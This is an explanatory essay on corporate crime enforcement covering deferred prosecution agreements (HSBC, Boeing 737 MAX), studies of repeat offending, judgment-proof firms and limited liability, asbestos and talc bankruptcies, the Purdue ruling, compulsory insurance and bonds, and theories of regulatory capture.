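The criminologist John Braithwaite found the 2016 conclusions credible but disputed the call for a more consistent measure of corporate crime. He argued in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) that policymakers care about safety violations mainly because they want fewer deaths and injuries, so a study that counts injuries, as the one in California did, can be more useful than one that counts offenses.

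Rorie, Alper and colleagues later questioned the method of their own meta-analysis in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018). A meta-analysis assumes that its studies all measure the same thing, but corporate crime includes both price-fixing and failing to report a workplace accident. They used their own data to show that differences between studies may reflect different kinds of offense, in which case an average across the studies may describe none of them well.

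### Rare disasters and determined concealment

The experiments worked because the harms they studied were common and easy to measure. A rare disaster is much harder to study this way. Suppose that one plant in 1,000 has a catastrophic accident each year, and that a new kind of inspection halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect in a year, a trial would need about 47,000 plants in each group, whereas the audit experiment had about 240.

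Repeating an auditor's readings catches false reports, but it can't catch a plant that behaves differently whenever anyone measures it. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run their pollution controls for the day. The engineers' surprise visits reduced that problem, but surprise tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, which detected when a car was being tested.

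The firms in these experiments were also small. The plants in the audit experiment each had less than about $2 million of capital, and the California firms averaged 34 employees at a single site. They could not fund decades of research and litigation as the tobacco companies did. The audit experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that its effects might fade if auditors began to collude with the engineers checking them.

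## Prosecution records of deferred prosecution and repeat offenders

American prosecutors often punish large companies without convicting them, because a conviction that closed a company with tens of thousands of employees would hurt far more people than the few who committed the crime.

### Guilty pleas, DPAs and NPAs

Few companies that face federal charges go to trial. Most plead guilty and are convicted, though a judge can reject the terms they negotiated. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), like McKinsey's over its work for Purdue, prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company meets agreed terms. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they normally file no charge and promise not to prosecute while the company meets the terms. Both usually include a financial penalty and changes to the company's internal controls. Some also require an independent monitor who checks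 on the company and reports to prosecutors.

A conviction can cripple a bank, a drug maker or a government contractor, because it may lose the licenses or contracts it depends on (Shirley, 2023, *Crime and Punishment*). Arthur Andersen's collapse showed that employees who had done nothing wrong could lose their jobs. Government agencies made only 34 deferred prosecution agreements from 1993 to 2005, according to De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) in *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*. In 2003, after criticism of the Andersen case, the Justice Department responded by adding deferred prosecution to its guidelines as an option, and by 2014 the total since 2000 had passed 300.

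Most companies still plead guilty, but the agreements tend to cover the biggest cases. Haugh and McCartney (2024) report an average of 38 agreements and 136 convictions a year from 2012 to 2021. In 2021 the average agreement brought in about $142 million, compared with about $11 million for other cases.

Andersen's collapse may be a poor guide to what happens to convicted companies. Shirley cites a study of companies convicted from 2001 to 2010 that found none had gone out of business as a result. But prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to fail, so the study doesn't show that those companies would have survived conviction.

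It is also unclear whether agreements protect bystanders such as employees and shareholders. De Franco and colleagues compared 109 companies that got agreements with 496 that the government prosecuted. After three years, the companies with agreements had grown about 11 percentage points less in both sales and employment, and their shares had performed 21 points worse. The agreements may not have caused this, since prosecutors could have offered them to companies already in deeper trouble.

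### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It also admitted moving money for customers in countries under American sanctions. It signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, accepted a monitor and paid about $1.9 billion, roughly a month's pre-tax profit. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

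Critics said that HSBC was "too big to jail", so important to the economy that prosecutors dared not convict it. The evidence largely supports them. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee, based on internal Treasury records, concluded that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution and that their superiors overruled them for fear of damage to the financial system. Britain's finance minister had written to the head of the Federal Reserve to warn of that danger. The staff worked for the administration's opponents, but Attorney General Eric Holder had himself told the Senate in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, though two months later he insisted that no bank was too big to jail.

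Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2014, and JPMorgan, Citicorp, Barclays and RBS did so in 2015. None of them failed as a result, which suggests that officials in 2012 overestimated the danger of convicting a large bank. But these banks survived partly because regulators let them keep their licenses, and a conviction that doesn't cost a bank its licenses is much closer to a deferred prosecution agreement.

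### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on the agency's behalf. Under this system, known as delegated certification, Boeing's employees did most of the approval work on the 737 MAX. New software on the aircraft, called MCAS, could push its nose down without any action by the pilots, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

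Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. The FAA decided for itself what training to require, but this gave little protection because it relied on what Boeing's technical pilots told it. In 2016 two of them learned that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than they had told the agency, and they did not correct what they had said. The FAA left MCAS out of its report on training, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it.

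Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A federal appeals court attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS, a flight-control system (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 5th Cir. 2026). Congress tightened delegated certification in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each employee of a large manufacturer who acts on the agency's behalf.

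In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the company the same day. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Most of the money went to airlines as compensation, $500 million went to the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine.

Boeing's fine equaled the amount prosecutors calculated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain makes fraud unprofitable only if the company is certain to pay it. Boeing also lost about $20 billion when regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, but the prospect of that loss could deter only managers who foresaw a crash.

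The DPA required Boeing to improve its compliance program, the staff and procedures meant to prevent lawbreaking, but did not impose an independent monitor. On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to letting Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor and to a diversity requirement in choosing one.

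In May 2025 the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge, instead of renegotiating the plea or going to trial. The agreement was worth about $1.1 billion, including a new $243.6 million payment toward the fine, more money for the crash victims' families, and spending on safety and compliance. Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant in place of a monitor.

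O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 but rejected much of the government's reasoning. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe. He called the government's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession. But precedent allowed him to refuse the dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe, or had given no adequate reasons.

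Some of the families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on March 31, 2026. It held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. It also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the dismissal. A lower court had found that the Justice Department violated the families' rights in 2021 by not consulting them, but in 2023 the Fifth Circuit dismissed their first challenge as premature. Their lawyer complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court went from calling the challenge too early to calling it too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

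Boeing therefore paid more after breaking its agreement, but it also escaped the charge. Grenadier and Grenadier (2024), in *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, show how a DPA can give a company a valuable option. Breaching looks very damaging at first, but it may become the better choice if the threat of prosecution weakens. Nothing shows that Boeing planned its breach this way. Still, a judge could block Boeing's guilty plea but not the more lenient NPA, which gives prosecutors and companies a reason to avoid pleas. Reilly, in *Sweetheart Deals, Deferred Prosecution, and Making a Mockery*, questions why judges have so little say over these agreements when they must review plea bargains.

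### Whether companies offend again

*Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 38 corporations that faced new federal criminal enforcement after an agreement. Of these, 24 received another agreement and 25 pleaded guilty, so at least 11 did both. The group's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* (2025) found that repeat offenders received 15% of the agreements with large corporations. Convicted companies also reoffend. Purdue Pharma, for example, pleaded guilty in 2007 and again in 2020. Public Citizen's figures can't show whether agreements work worse than convictions, because neither comes with a matching rate for companies that pleaded guilty.

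Shirley made that comparison for American public companies, using 212 settlements from 2001 to 2018, of which 127 were agreements and 85 were guilty pleas. She measured how each company's conduct changed after its first settlement. The results show the change in the yearly chance of misconduct, in percentage points. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large between the two groups if the type of settlement made no difference.

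| Later misconduct | Original crime | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes the Justice Department prosecuted | Any | −14 | +2 | 4% |
| | Financial | −18 | −21 | 89% |
| Accounting misconduct the SEC punished | Any | −8 | 0 | 12% |
| | Financial | −10 | +8 | Under 1% |
| Violations of regulations | Any | +7 | 0 | 12% |
| | Financial | +9 | +15 | 31% |

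Shirley concludes that agreements deter serious crime better than convictions do, but leave companies more likely to violate regulations. The first conclusion holds when all crimes are analyzed together, but not for financial crimes alone, which make up about half the sample. The evidence for the second is weaker, because chance could explain the difference and, among financial offenders, companies that pleaded guilty were more likely to violate regulations.

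Some of the apparent drop in crime may also come from how she measured it. She counted every year in which a company committed a crime that prosecutors later punished, which seems to include the original offense. A company whose ten-year bribery scheme has just ended will look reformed whatever prosecutors do. Her data also end in 2018, so they miss many recent crimes that prosecutors had not yet uncovered by then.

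Agreements made up 60% of the settlements in Shirley's sample, so they would probably account for most repeat offenders even if agreements and convictions had the same effect on reoffending. According to Shirley, earlier studies did find that most repeat offenders had settled through agreements, and critics took this as evidence that agreements do not work.

Counts of repeat offenders can also mislead if they ignore when the second crime took place. HSBC signed another DPA in 2018, over currency trades its staff had made in 2010 and 2011. A count of agreements would include it as a repeat offender, but the trades came before its 2012 agreement, so they aren't evidence that the agreement failed to deter it. A study that counts only new prosecutions would also miss Boeing, which failed to carry out the reforms it had promised.

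Officials in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division used this distinction in 2011 to argue that reoffending by price-fixers had practically disappeared. They looked for companies that had joined a new cartel after an American conviction, and found none among those convicted since 1999. The economist John Connor had counted hundreds of repeat offenders worldwide, but he included companies that had joined several cartels before anyone punished them. The officials' definition is the right one for judging deterrence. But cartels are secret, so some companies may have reoffended undetected.

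### Why agreements and pleas are hard to compare

Prosecutors tend to give agreements to larger companies and prosecute smaller ones. According to Common Dreams (2024), a progressive news site, 10 of the 14 companies that got agreements in 2023 had at least 5,000 employees, while about 76% of those prosecuted had 50 or fewer. Even among the public companies in Shirley's data, those with agreements had average assets of $75 billion, compared with $28 billion for those that pleaded guilty. Outcomes also varied by crime, with companies pleading guilty in 30 of her 34 environmental cases but only 5 of 43 cases under the foreign bribery law.

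Deferred prosecution agreements look worse than they are when judged by repeat offenses. Large companies have more chances to offend. Suppose each division of a company has a 2% chance of committing a crime within five years. A company with 20 separate divisions then has a 33% chance of reoffending, even if its managers are as honest as those of a company with one division. Large companies also attract more investigators, and a monitor may uncover crimes that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

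Other kinds of selection make deferred prosecution agreements look better. Prosecutors favor companies that cooperate and have already begun to reform, and those companies might have behaved well after a conviction too. Shirley compared each company with its own past. This controls for fixed differences such as industry, but not for a change of management that both won the company an agreement and improved its conduct.

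### The case for agreements

The main argument for agreements is that they let prosecutors require reforms. Of the 127 agreements in Shirley's sample, 88 required a new or improved compliance program and 36 required a monitor. Courts ordered a compliance program for only 18 of the 110 organizations they sentenced in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The reforms can cost more than the penalty. Walmart paid $137 million under a 2019 agreement over foreign bribery, and estimated that compliance improvements and internal investigations had cost it more than $900 million.

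It is doubtful that the reforms last. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied companies with government-appointed monitors and, according to Shirley, found fewer violations while the monitor was there and more after the monitor left. Pollution rose similarly on days when the air monitors were off. Shirley herself found no significant extra benefit from monitors or required compliance programs.

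Leniency may also bring more crimes to light. *Non-Prosecution of Corporations* (Alexander and Lee, 2018) analyzes agreements as a reward for cooperation. Under the deterrence condition, half the sanction deters just as well if leniency doubles the chance of punishment. A company that expects a conviction either way has little reason to report itself. None of the 36 organizations whose fines judges calculated under the sentencing guidelines in fiscal 2025 had done so. Public Citizen objects that a company can tolerate lawbreaking and then "discover" it when investigators are about to.

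Corporate crimes can also be hard to prove, because knowledge is spread among many employees. A jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot tried over the MAX. Difficulty of proof is a much weaker argument once a company has confessed, as O'Connor pointed out.

Finally, a conviction may add little to the punishment. Critics claim that agreements spare companies the reputational damage of a guilty plea. Alexander and Arlen dispute this in *Does Conviction Matter*, arguing that customers and investors react to what a company did, which they learn under either kind of settlement. But a conviction matters for later sentencing. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines* explains that the guidelines count earlier DPAs in an individual's criminal record but not in a corporation's. Judges found a recent record of similar misconduct in only 2 of those 36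 organizations, a count that may therefore understate how many had offended before.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Federal courts sentenced 304 organizations in 2000 and 80 in fiscal 2024, the fewest in three decades. The number rose to 110 in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Cases take years, so most of the 110 cases probably began under President Biden. About two-thirds of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees. The median fine was $500,000, and a fifth could not pay in full.

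New settlements fell from 104 in 2024 to 74 in 2025, according to *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies. The 2025 settlements included eight DPAs and six NPAs. The money recovered fell from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026) reports that guilty pleas made up 76% of the 2025 settlements, much as in earlier years. That implies about 56 pleas, but another law firm, Paul, Weiss, found 21 in public records, so the totals depend heavily on which cases each firm includes.

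The department also ended several monitorships early in 2025 and adopted a policy of imposing fewer. Its Fraud Section now oversees 39 companies under settlements, and 33 of them report on themselves instead of having an independent monitor, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*.

Between January and mid-July 2026, 12 companies pleaded guilty and at least six signed deferred prosecution agreements, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Common Dreams (2026) cites. Officials have said they want to prosecute employees instead of companies. But in the cases of Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, they charged neither the company nor any employees, even though prosecutors thought executives or managers had been involved.

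Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has canceled enforcement it inherited against 205 corporations. The tally includes civil lawsuits and investigations that had produced no charges, so not all of these companies had committed crimes. In January the group estimated that 18 of them had avoided $3.1 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump also pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which had pleaded guilty the year before. This appears to be the first pardon of a corporation.

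## Bankruptcy and limited liability as ways out of paying

A company that loses a lawsuit may be unable to pay the damages, just as the convicted companies could not pay their fines in full. Some companies cause more harm than they could ever pay for, and others arrange in advance for the unit that does the harm to have few assets.

### The judgment-proof problem

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in a chemical company risks only that $1,000, however much the company owes to people it has poisoned. This lets people invest in many companies without watching each one closely, and it helped stock markets grow. A parent company has the same protection from the debts of its subsidiaries, the companies it owns.

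Victims bear whatever harm exceeds the company's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this changes a firm's behavior. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, and could halve that risk by spending $2 million a year. The precaution would prevent $5 million a year in expected harm. But the firm can never pay more than its $50 million, so the precaution would save it only $250,000 a year in expected damages, and the firm skips it. Larger damages would not change this, because a $10 billion judgment costs the firm no more than a $50 million one.

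If the firm is strictly liable, meaning it has to pay for every accident it causes, the precaution is worthwhile to it only once its assets exceed $400 million. Under a negligence rule the threshold is $200 million, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Shavell concluded that a lack of assets weakens negligence less than it weakens strict liability.

Lack of assets also leads firms into businesses they should stay out of. The firm in the example causes an expected $10 million of harm a year but expects to pay only $500,000, so it will run a plant that earns $1 million a year before accident costs.

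Such firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full coverage would cost this one about $10 million a year, and 95% of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on victims. Large firms can face the same problem. Shavell noted that liability for a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even a large enterprise's assets, and liability for harm caused by an AI system may do the same to its developer.

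### What happened when parent companies gained protection

Poor firms differ from rich ones in many ways, so comparing their pollution records would prove little. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found a natural experiment in Superfund, the 1980 American law on toxic waste sites. The law lets the EPA make the "owners or operators" of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a subsidiary.

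Congress did not specify when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's plant, and the regional federal appeals courts disagreed. In seven of the eleven regions, a parent could be liable because it controlled the subsidiary, and in three of those seven, having the power to control it was enough. In the other four regions, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

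In June 1998 the Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods*, holding that a parent does not become an operator by supervising a subsidiary in the usual ways, such as appointing its directors and approving its budget. A parent that has not abused the corporate form is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in the seven regions and changed little in the other four.

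Akey and Appel used data from 1994 to 2003 to compare the change in ground pollution at plants in the two groups of regions. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. A parent's money troubles or an industry-wide change in how a chemical was handled could not explain the difference, because they compared plants with the same parent and emissions of the same chemicals.

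A regional boom or a change in local attitudes would also have affected plants without a parent company, but those plants showed no such rise. Emissions into air and water, which Superfund cleanups rarely deal with, did not change significantly either. The rise was concentrated among subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, whose parents had been the most likely to end up paying for a cleanup. Akey and Appel urge caution about this last result, because within such subgroups the newly protected plants differed from the comparison plants in several other ways.

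The plants did not produce detectably more or employ more people. They cut back on prevention, becoming at least 15% less likely to change their production processes to reduce waste. Their parent companies made the same choice as the firm in Shavell's problem.

A rise of 5% to 9% is modest, but other rules on handling waste stayed in force, so the study measures the effect of removing one layer of liability. The percentage is also less exact than it looks, because plants report their own emissions and about 85% of the records show no ground emissions.

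### Moving the danger to smaller firms

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that large companies would avoid liability for diseases that take decades to appear by handing their most hazardous tasks to small, separate companies, which have few assets and may have closed before anyone falls ill. They examined how small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts made it easier to sue over such diseases. More small corporations entered the hazardous industries as the threat of liability grew.

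Later evidence supports part of this account. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied state laws that made polluters strictly liable for toxic releases. The laws reduced the number and severity of releases. But in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they had taken on the riskier processes. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so these processes may have moved to existing small firms instead of new ones.

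Oil and gas companies can sell a liability before it comes due. An operator must plug a well at the end of its life to stop it from leaking methane and contaminating groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Low-value wells changed hands more often and tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not been sold.

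Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small operator with low costs can keep a weak well producing longer. That does not explain the gap for wells that were already idle.

### From Johns-Manville to the Texas two-step

A company that still has plenty of money can use bankruptcy to limit what it pays. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 while still solvent. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits from people with asbestos diseases and expected many more. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, so these stopped at once.

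Johns-Manville emerged from bankruptcy free of asbestos claims, and a trust took over paying victims. The trust received most of the company's stock, so the old shareholders lost most of their stake. The trust still ran short of money within a few years, and by the mid-1990s it was paying only 10% of the value of each claim. Calhoun and Hiller concluded that powerful companies could postpone liability and sometimes escape it, but that the reorganization was not a travesty of justice, because a surviving company can keep earning money for people who fall ill later.

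In 1994 Congress wrote trusts for asbestos claims into bankruptcy law. If 75% of the voting claimants agree, a court can send all present and future claims to a trust and protect insurers and other parties that never filed for bankruptcy. More than 100 companies with asbestos claims have gone bankrupt.

The "Texas two-step" spares the owners the cost that Johns-Manville's shareholders bore. Texas law lets a company split itself in two and decide which half gets which assets and debts. The company puts its valuable business in one half and the lawsuits in the other. The half with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which stops the suits while the business carries on outside the court's supervision. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, used this method for its asbestos claims in 2017.

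In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson tried to use bankruptcy to avoid paying claims over its talc-based baby powder. Tens of thousands of women claimed that the powder had given them ovarian cancer, and others claimed that asbestos in it had given them mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. The company moved the claims into a new unit, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later.

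Stripping a unit of assets to cheat its creditors is illegal, so Johnson & Johnson promised to fund LTL's talc payments up to about $61.5 billion. Because of that promise, a federal appeals court ruled in January 2023 that LTL was not in financial distress and did not belong in bankruptcy. LTL filed again in April, about two hours after the first case ended, with a smaller funding promise and an offer of $8.9 billion to claimants. A judge dismissed that case in July, also because LTL was not in financial distress.

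Johnson & Johnson tried a third time in September 2024, using another new unit and a court in Houston, and offered about $8 billion over 25 years. The judge rejected the plan in March 2025. He found serious irregularities in the claimants' vote and objected that the plan would release other companies from claims without valid consent.

The method can still delay lawsuits. The first two filings kept most talc cases out of court for nearly two years, and courts in North Carolina, which are under a different appeals court, let Georgia-Pacific's unit stay in bankruptcy for years.

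### How strong the talc claims were

On July 27, 2026, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion settlement of the roughly 76,000 remaining ovarian cancer claims, an average of about $72,000 per claim before lawyers' fees. The company will pay no more than $3 billion in 2027 and nothing further before 2028. The deal depends on participation by law firms representing at least 95% of the claims.

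The plaintiffs settled from a weak position. After a hearing on whether their experts' methods were reliable, they withdrew the experts in two test cases who were to testify that talc had caused each woman's cancer. On July 22 the court ordered the plaintiffs to show why it should not dismiss the remaining claims for lack of such proof. Johnson & Johnson maintains that talc is safe and says the company had already won the great majority of ovarian cancer trials.

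Talc may cause cancer even if individual plaintiffs cannot prove that it caused theirs. As with leaded gasoline, each plaintiff must show that talc more likely than not caused her own cancer. If talc raises the risk of ovarian cancer by 30%, then 100 of every 130 cases among users would have happened anyway, and the chance that talc caused any particular one is about 23%. Talc would then have caused about 17,500 of 76,000 such cancers, but statistics alone could not show which ones. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified talc as probably carcinogenic in 2024. In an earlier case, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $2.1 billion to 20 women and their families after losing its appeals.

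Companies have reason to seek a cap on their payments whether the claims against them are strong or weak, so the three bankruptcies are little evidence of whether talc causes cancer. Doubts about the claims do not justify the bankruptcies either, since a solvent company can contest weak claims in court. Johnson & Johnson eventually did so, and its settlement is smaller than the plan that failed in 2025, though that plan would also have bound people who fell ill later.

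### The Purdue ruling and consent

Purdue Pharma's owners, the Sackler family, wanted the protection of bankruptcy without going bankrupt themselves. As lawsuits over OxyContin mounted, they began what the Supreme Court's opinion called a "milking program". They took as much as 70% of Purdue's revenue each year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* (2024). They had withdrawn about $11 billion by the time Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. They then offered to return up to $6 billion if the court barred all opioid lawsuits against family members, including suits by victims who had not agreed to the deal.

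In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) explains the majority's reasoning. In bankruptcy, a debtor hands over virtually everything it owns in exchange for relief from its debts. The Sacklers wanted that relief but had not handed over all their assets. Purdue relied on a clause that lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision". The majority read the clause in light of the items listed before it, all of which concern the bankrupt company's own rights and debts. Congress had also expressly authorized such releases in asbestos cases, which would have been unnecessary if courts could already grant them in any bankruptcy.

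Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the four dissenters in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L. P.* (2024) that the ruling would be devastating for more than 100,000 victims. He warned that without the releases there was no good reason to believe any of them would ever recover anything.

That prediction proved wrong. The parties negotiated for more than a year, and the Sacklers agreed to contribute about $6.5 billion, more than before. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* (2025) reports that creditors could keep their right to sue the family if they accepted a smaller payment. More than 99% of those who voted supported the plan. The threat of lawsuits from people who might refuse seems to have gotten the victims as a group more money, although they waited longer for it.

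The majority opinion did not define consent to a release, so lower courts now have to decide whether a claimant who never returns the ballot has agreed to one.

### The case for bankruptcy

Bankruptcy can treat victims more equally than lawsuits do. Suppose a company has $1 billion and 10,000 people each have a valid claim for $1 million. If they sue separately, the first thousand to win can take everything, and the other 9,000 get nothing. A bankruptcy court can pay each of them $100,000, or somewhat less if it sets money aside for people who are not yet ill. Kavanaugh adds that lawsuits grouped before one judge cannot do this reliably, because claimants can opt out of a settlement that nearly everyone else wants. In bankruptcy, a class of creditors accepts a plan if more than half of those who vote support it and those supporters hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to the voters.

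A. H. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985 over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured its users. Nearly 200,000 people filed claims, and the company's bankruptcy plan provided for paying the victims in full.

Supporters also argue, correctly, that one proceeding can be faster than thousands of trials, but Purdue's bankruptcy took more than six years, and Johnson & Johnson's three attempts ended without a plan. The argument for equal treatment is stronger, but it applies mainly to companies that cannot pay everyone, so it gives little support to a two-step by a company that can.

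Even a fair bankruptcy only divides a company's remaining assets. It does not make the company act more carefully beforehand, and a company that expects bankruptcy to limit its losses has less reason to be careful.

### Insurance, bonds and owner liability

Compulsory insurance can make a firm pay for its risks in advance. The firm in the first example would have to buy $1 billion of coverage for about $10 million a year. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the $2 million precaution, taking it will cut the premium by $5 million, so the firm will take it. If the insurer cannot check, the firm loses even the small incentive it had, because its own $50 million is no longer at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) confirms that the effect on care depends on what insurers can observe.

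Insurers can observe a good deal about underground fuel tanks. State funds once insured gas stations in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, and charged every owner the same low fee. Michigan closed its fund in 1995, and owners had to buy private insurance. One insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* reports that annual leaks in Michigan fell from 6.5 to 2.6 per 100 facilities. In Illinois, which kept its fund, they fell from 5.2 to 2.8.

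Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. Private insurance could also have discouraged owners from reporting leaks, since a leak raised the premium by 10 to 20%. The researchers think this is unlikely because hiding a leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors tested the site whenever an owner replaced a tank.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a 2001 Texas rule that required oil and gas drillers to buy coverage for damage beyond their own assets. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy, the rule should have changed their behavior most. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations barely changed. Many small drillers cut production and those with the worst records left the industry, so production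 shifted to larger firms with better records.

A bond works similarly. Before starting work, the firm puts up money or pays a financial company to guarantee it, and the state keeps the money if the firm doesn't clean up. Legislatures often set the amount too low. Jacqueline Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds for oil and gas wells with the cost of plugging abandoned ones, and found that in 11 of 13 states the bonds would not cover the average cost per well.

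A bond large enough for the worst case creates a different problem, because it can exclude owners who could pay for the expected harm. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but accidents are so rare that the expected harm is only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay the $100,000. He raises the same objection to any minimum asset requirement.

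Governments can also make owners liable for more than they invested. Before the 1930s, American bank shareholders could lose a further sum if their bank failed. Applying such a rule to everyone who owns a few shares would discourage ordinary investment. That objection is much weaker for parent companies, which already supervise their subsidiaries and can order them to take more care. The rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* suggests that parents give such orders when they might have to pay.

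Owner liability would also give owners less reason to empty a company before its victims can collect. American bankruptcy law lets a court reverse suspicious transfers made in the two years before a filing, and state laws usually extend that period to about four years. The Sacklers' withdrawals went back more than a decade.

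## Studies of lobbying and regulatory capture

Bankruptcy limits what a company pays under existing law. Through lobbying, companies can also get the law changed or persuade officials to enforce it less strictly. Some economists have argued since the 1970s that companies usually succeed at this, but much of the evidence can't distinguish a company that won leniency by lobbying from one that would have received it anyway.

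### Stigler's theory

In 1971 the economist George Stigler explained why companies tend to beat the public in contests over regulation. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $20 million a year and be worth $3 a year to each of 100 million customers. Its total benefit would be three times its total cost. But each company has enough at stake to hire lobbyists to stop the rule, while a customer who spent an afternoon studying it would give up time worth more than $3.

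Small groups can also organize more easily, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Five companies can share the cost of a lobbying campaign and notice if one doesn't pay. They can also offer campaign money to politicians and future jobs to officials. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

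George Stigler's theory was mostly about rules that industries want, such as licenses that keep out competitors. In one test, he looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This fits his theory, but states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as officials who cared only about the public would have done.

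An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. If industries generally controlled their regulators, the EPA would not have removed lead from gasoline, and OSHA would not have cut the vinyl chloride limit to 1 ppm.

### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 collection of studies, that critics often misdiagnose capture. People often call a rule captured simply because it is weak. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that repeatedly favors the industry over the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, 2016). Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show what the public interest required, that policy departed from it in the industry's favor, and that the industry's efforts caused the departure.

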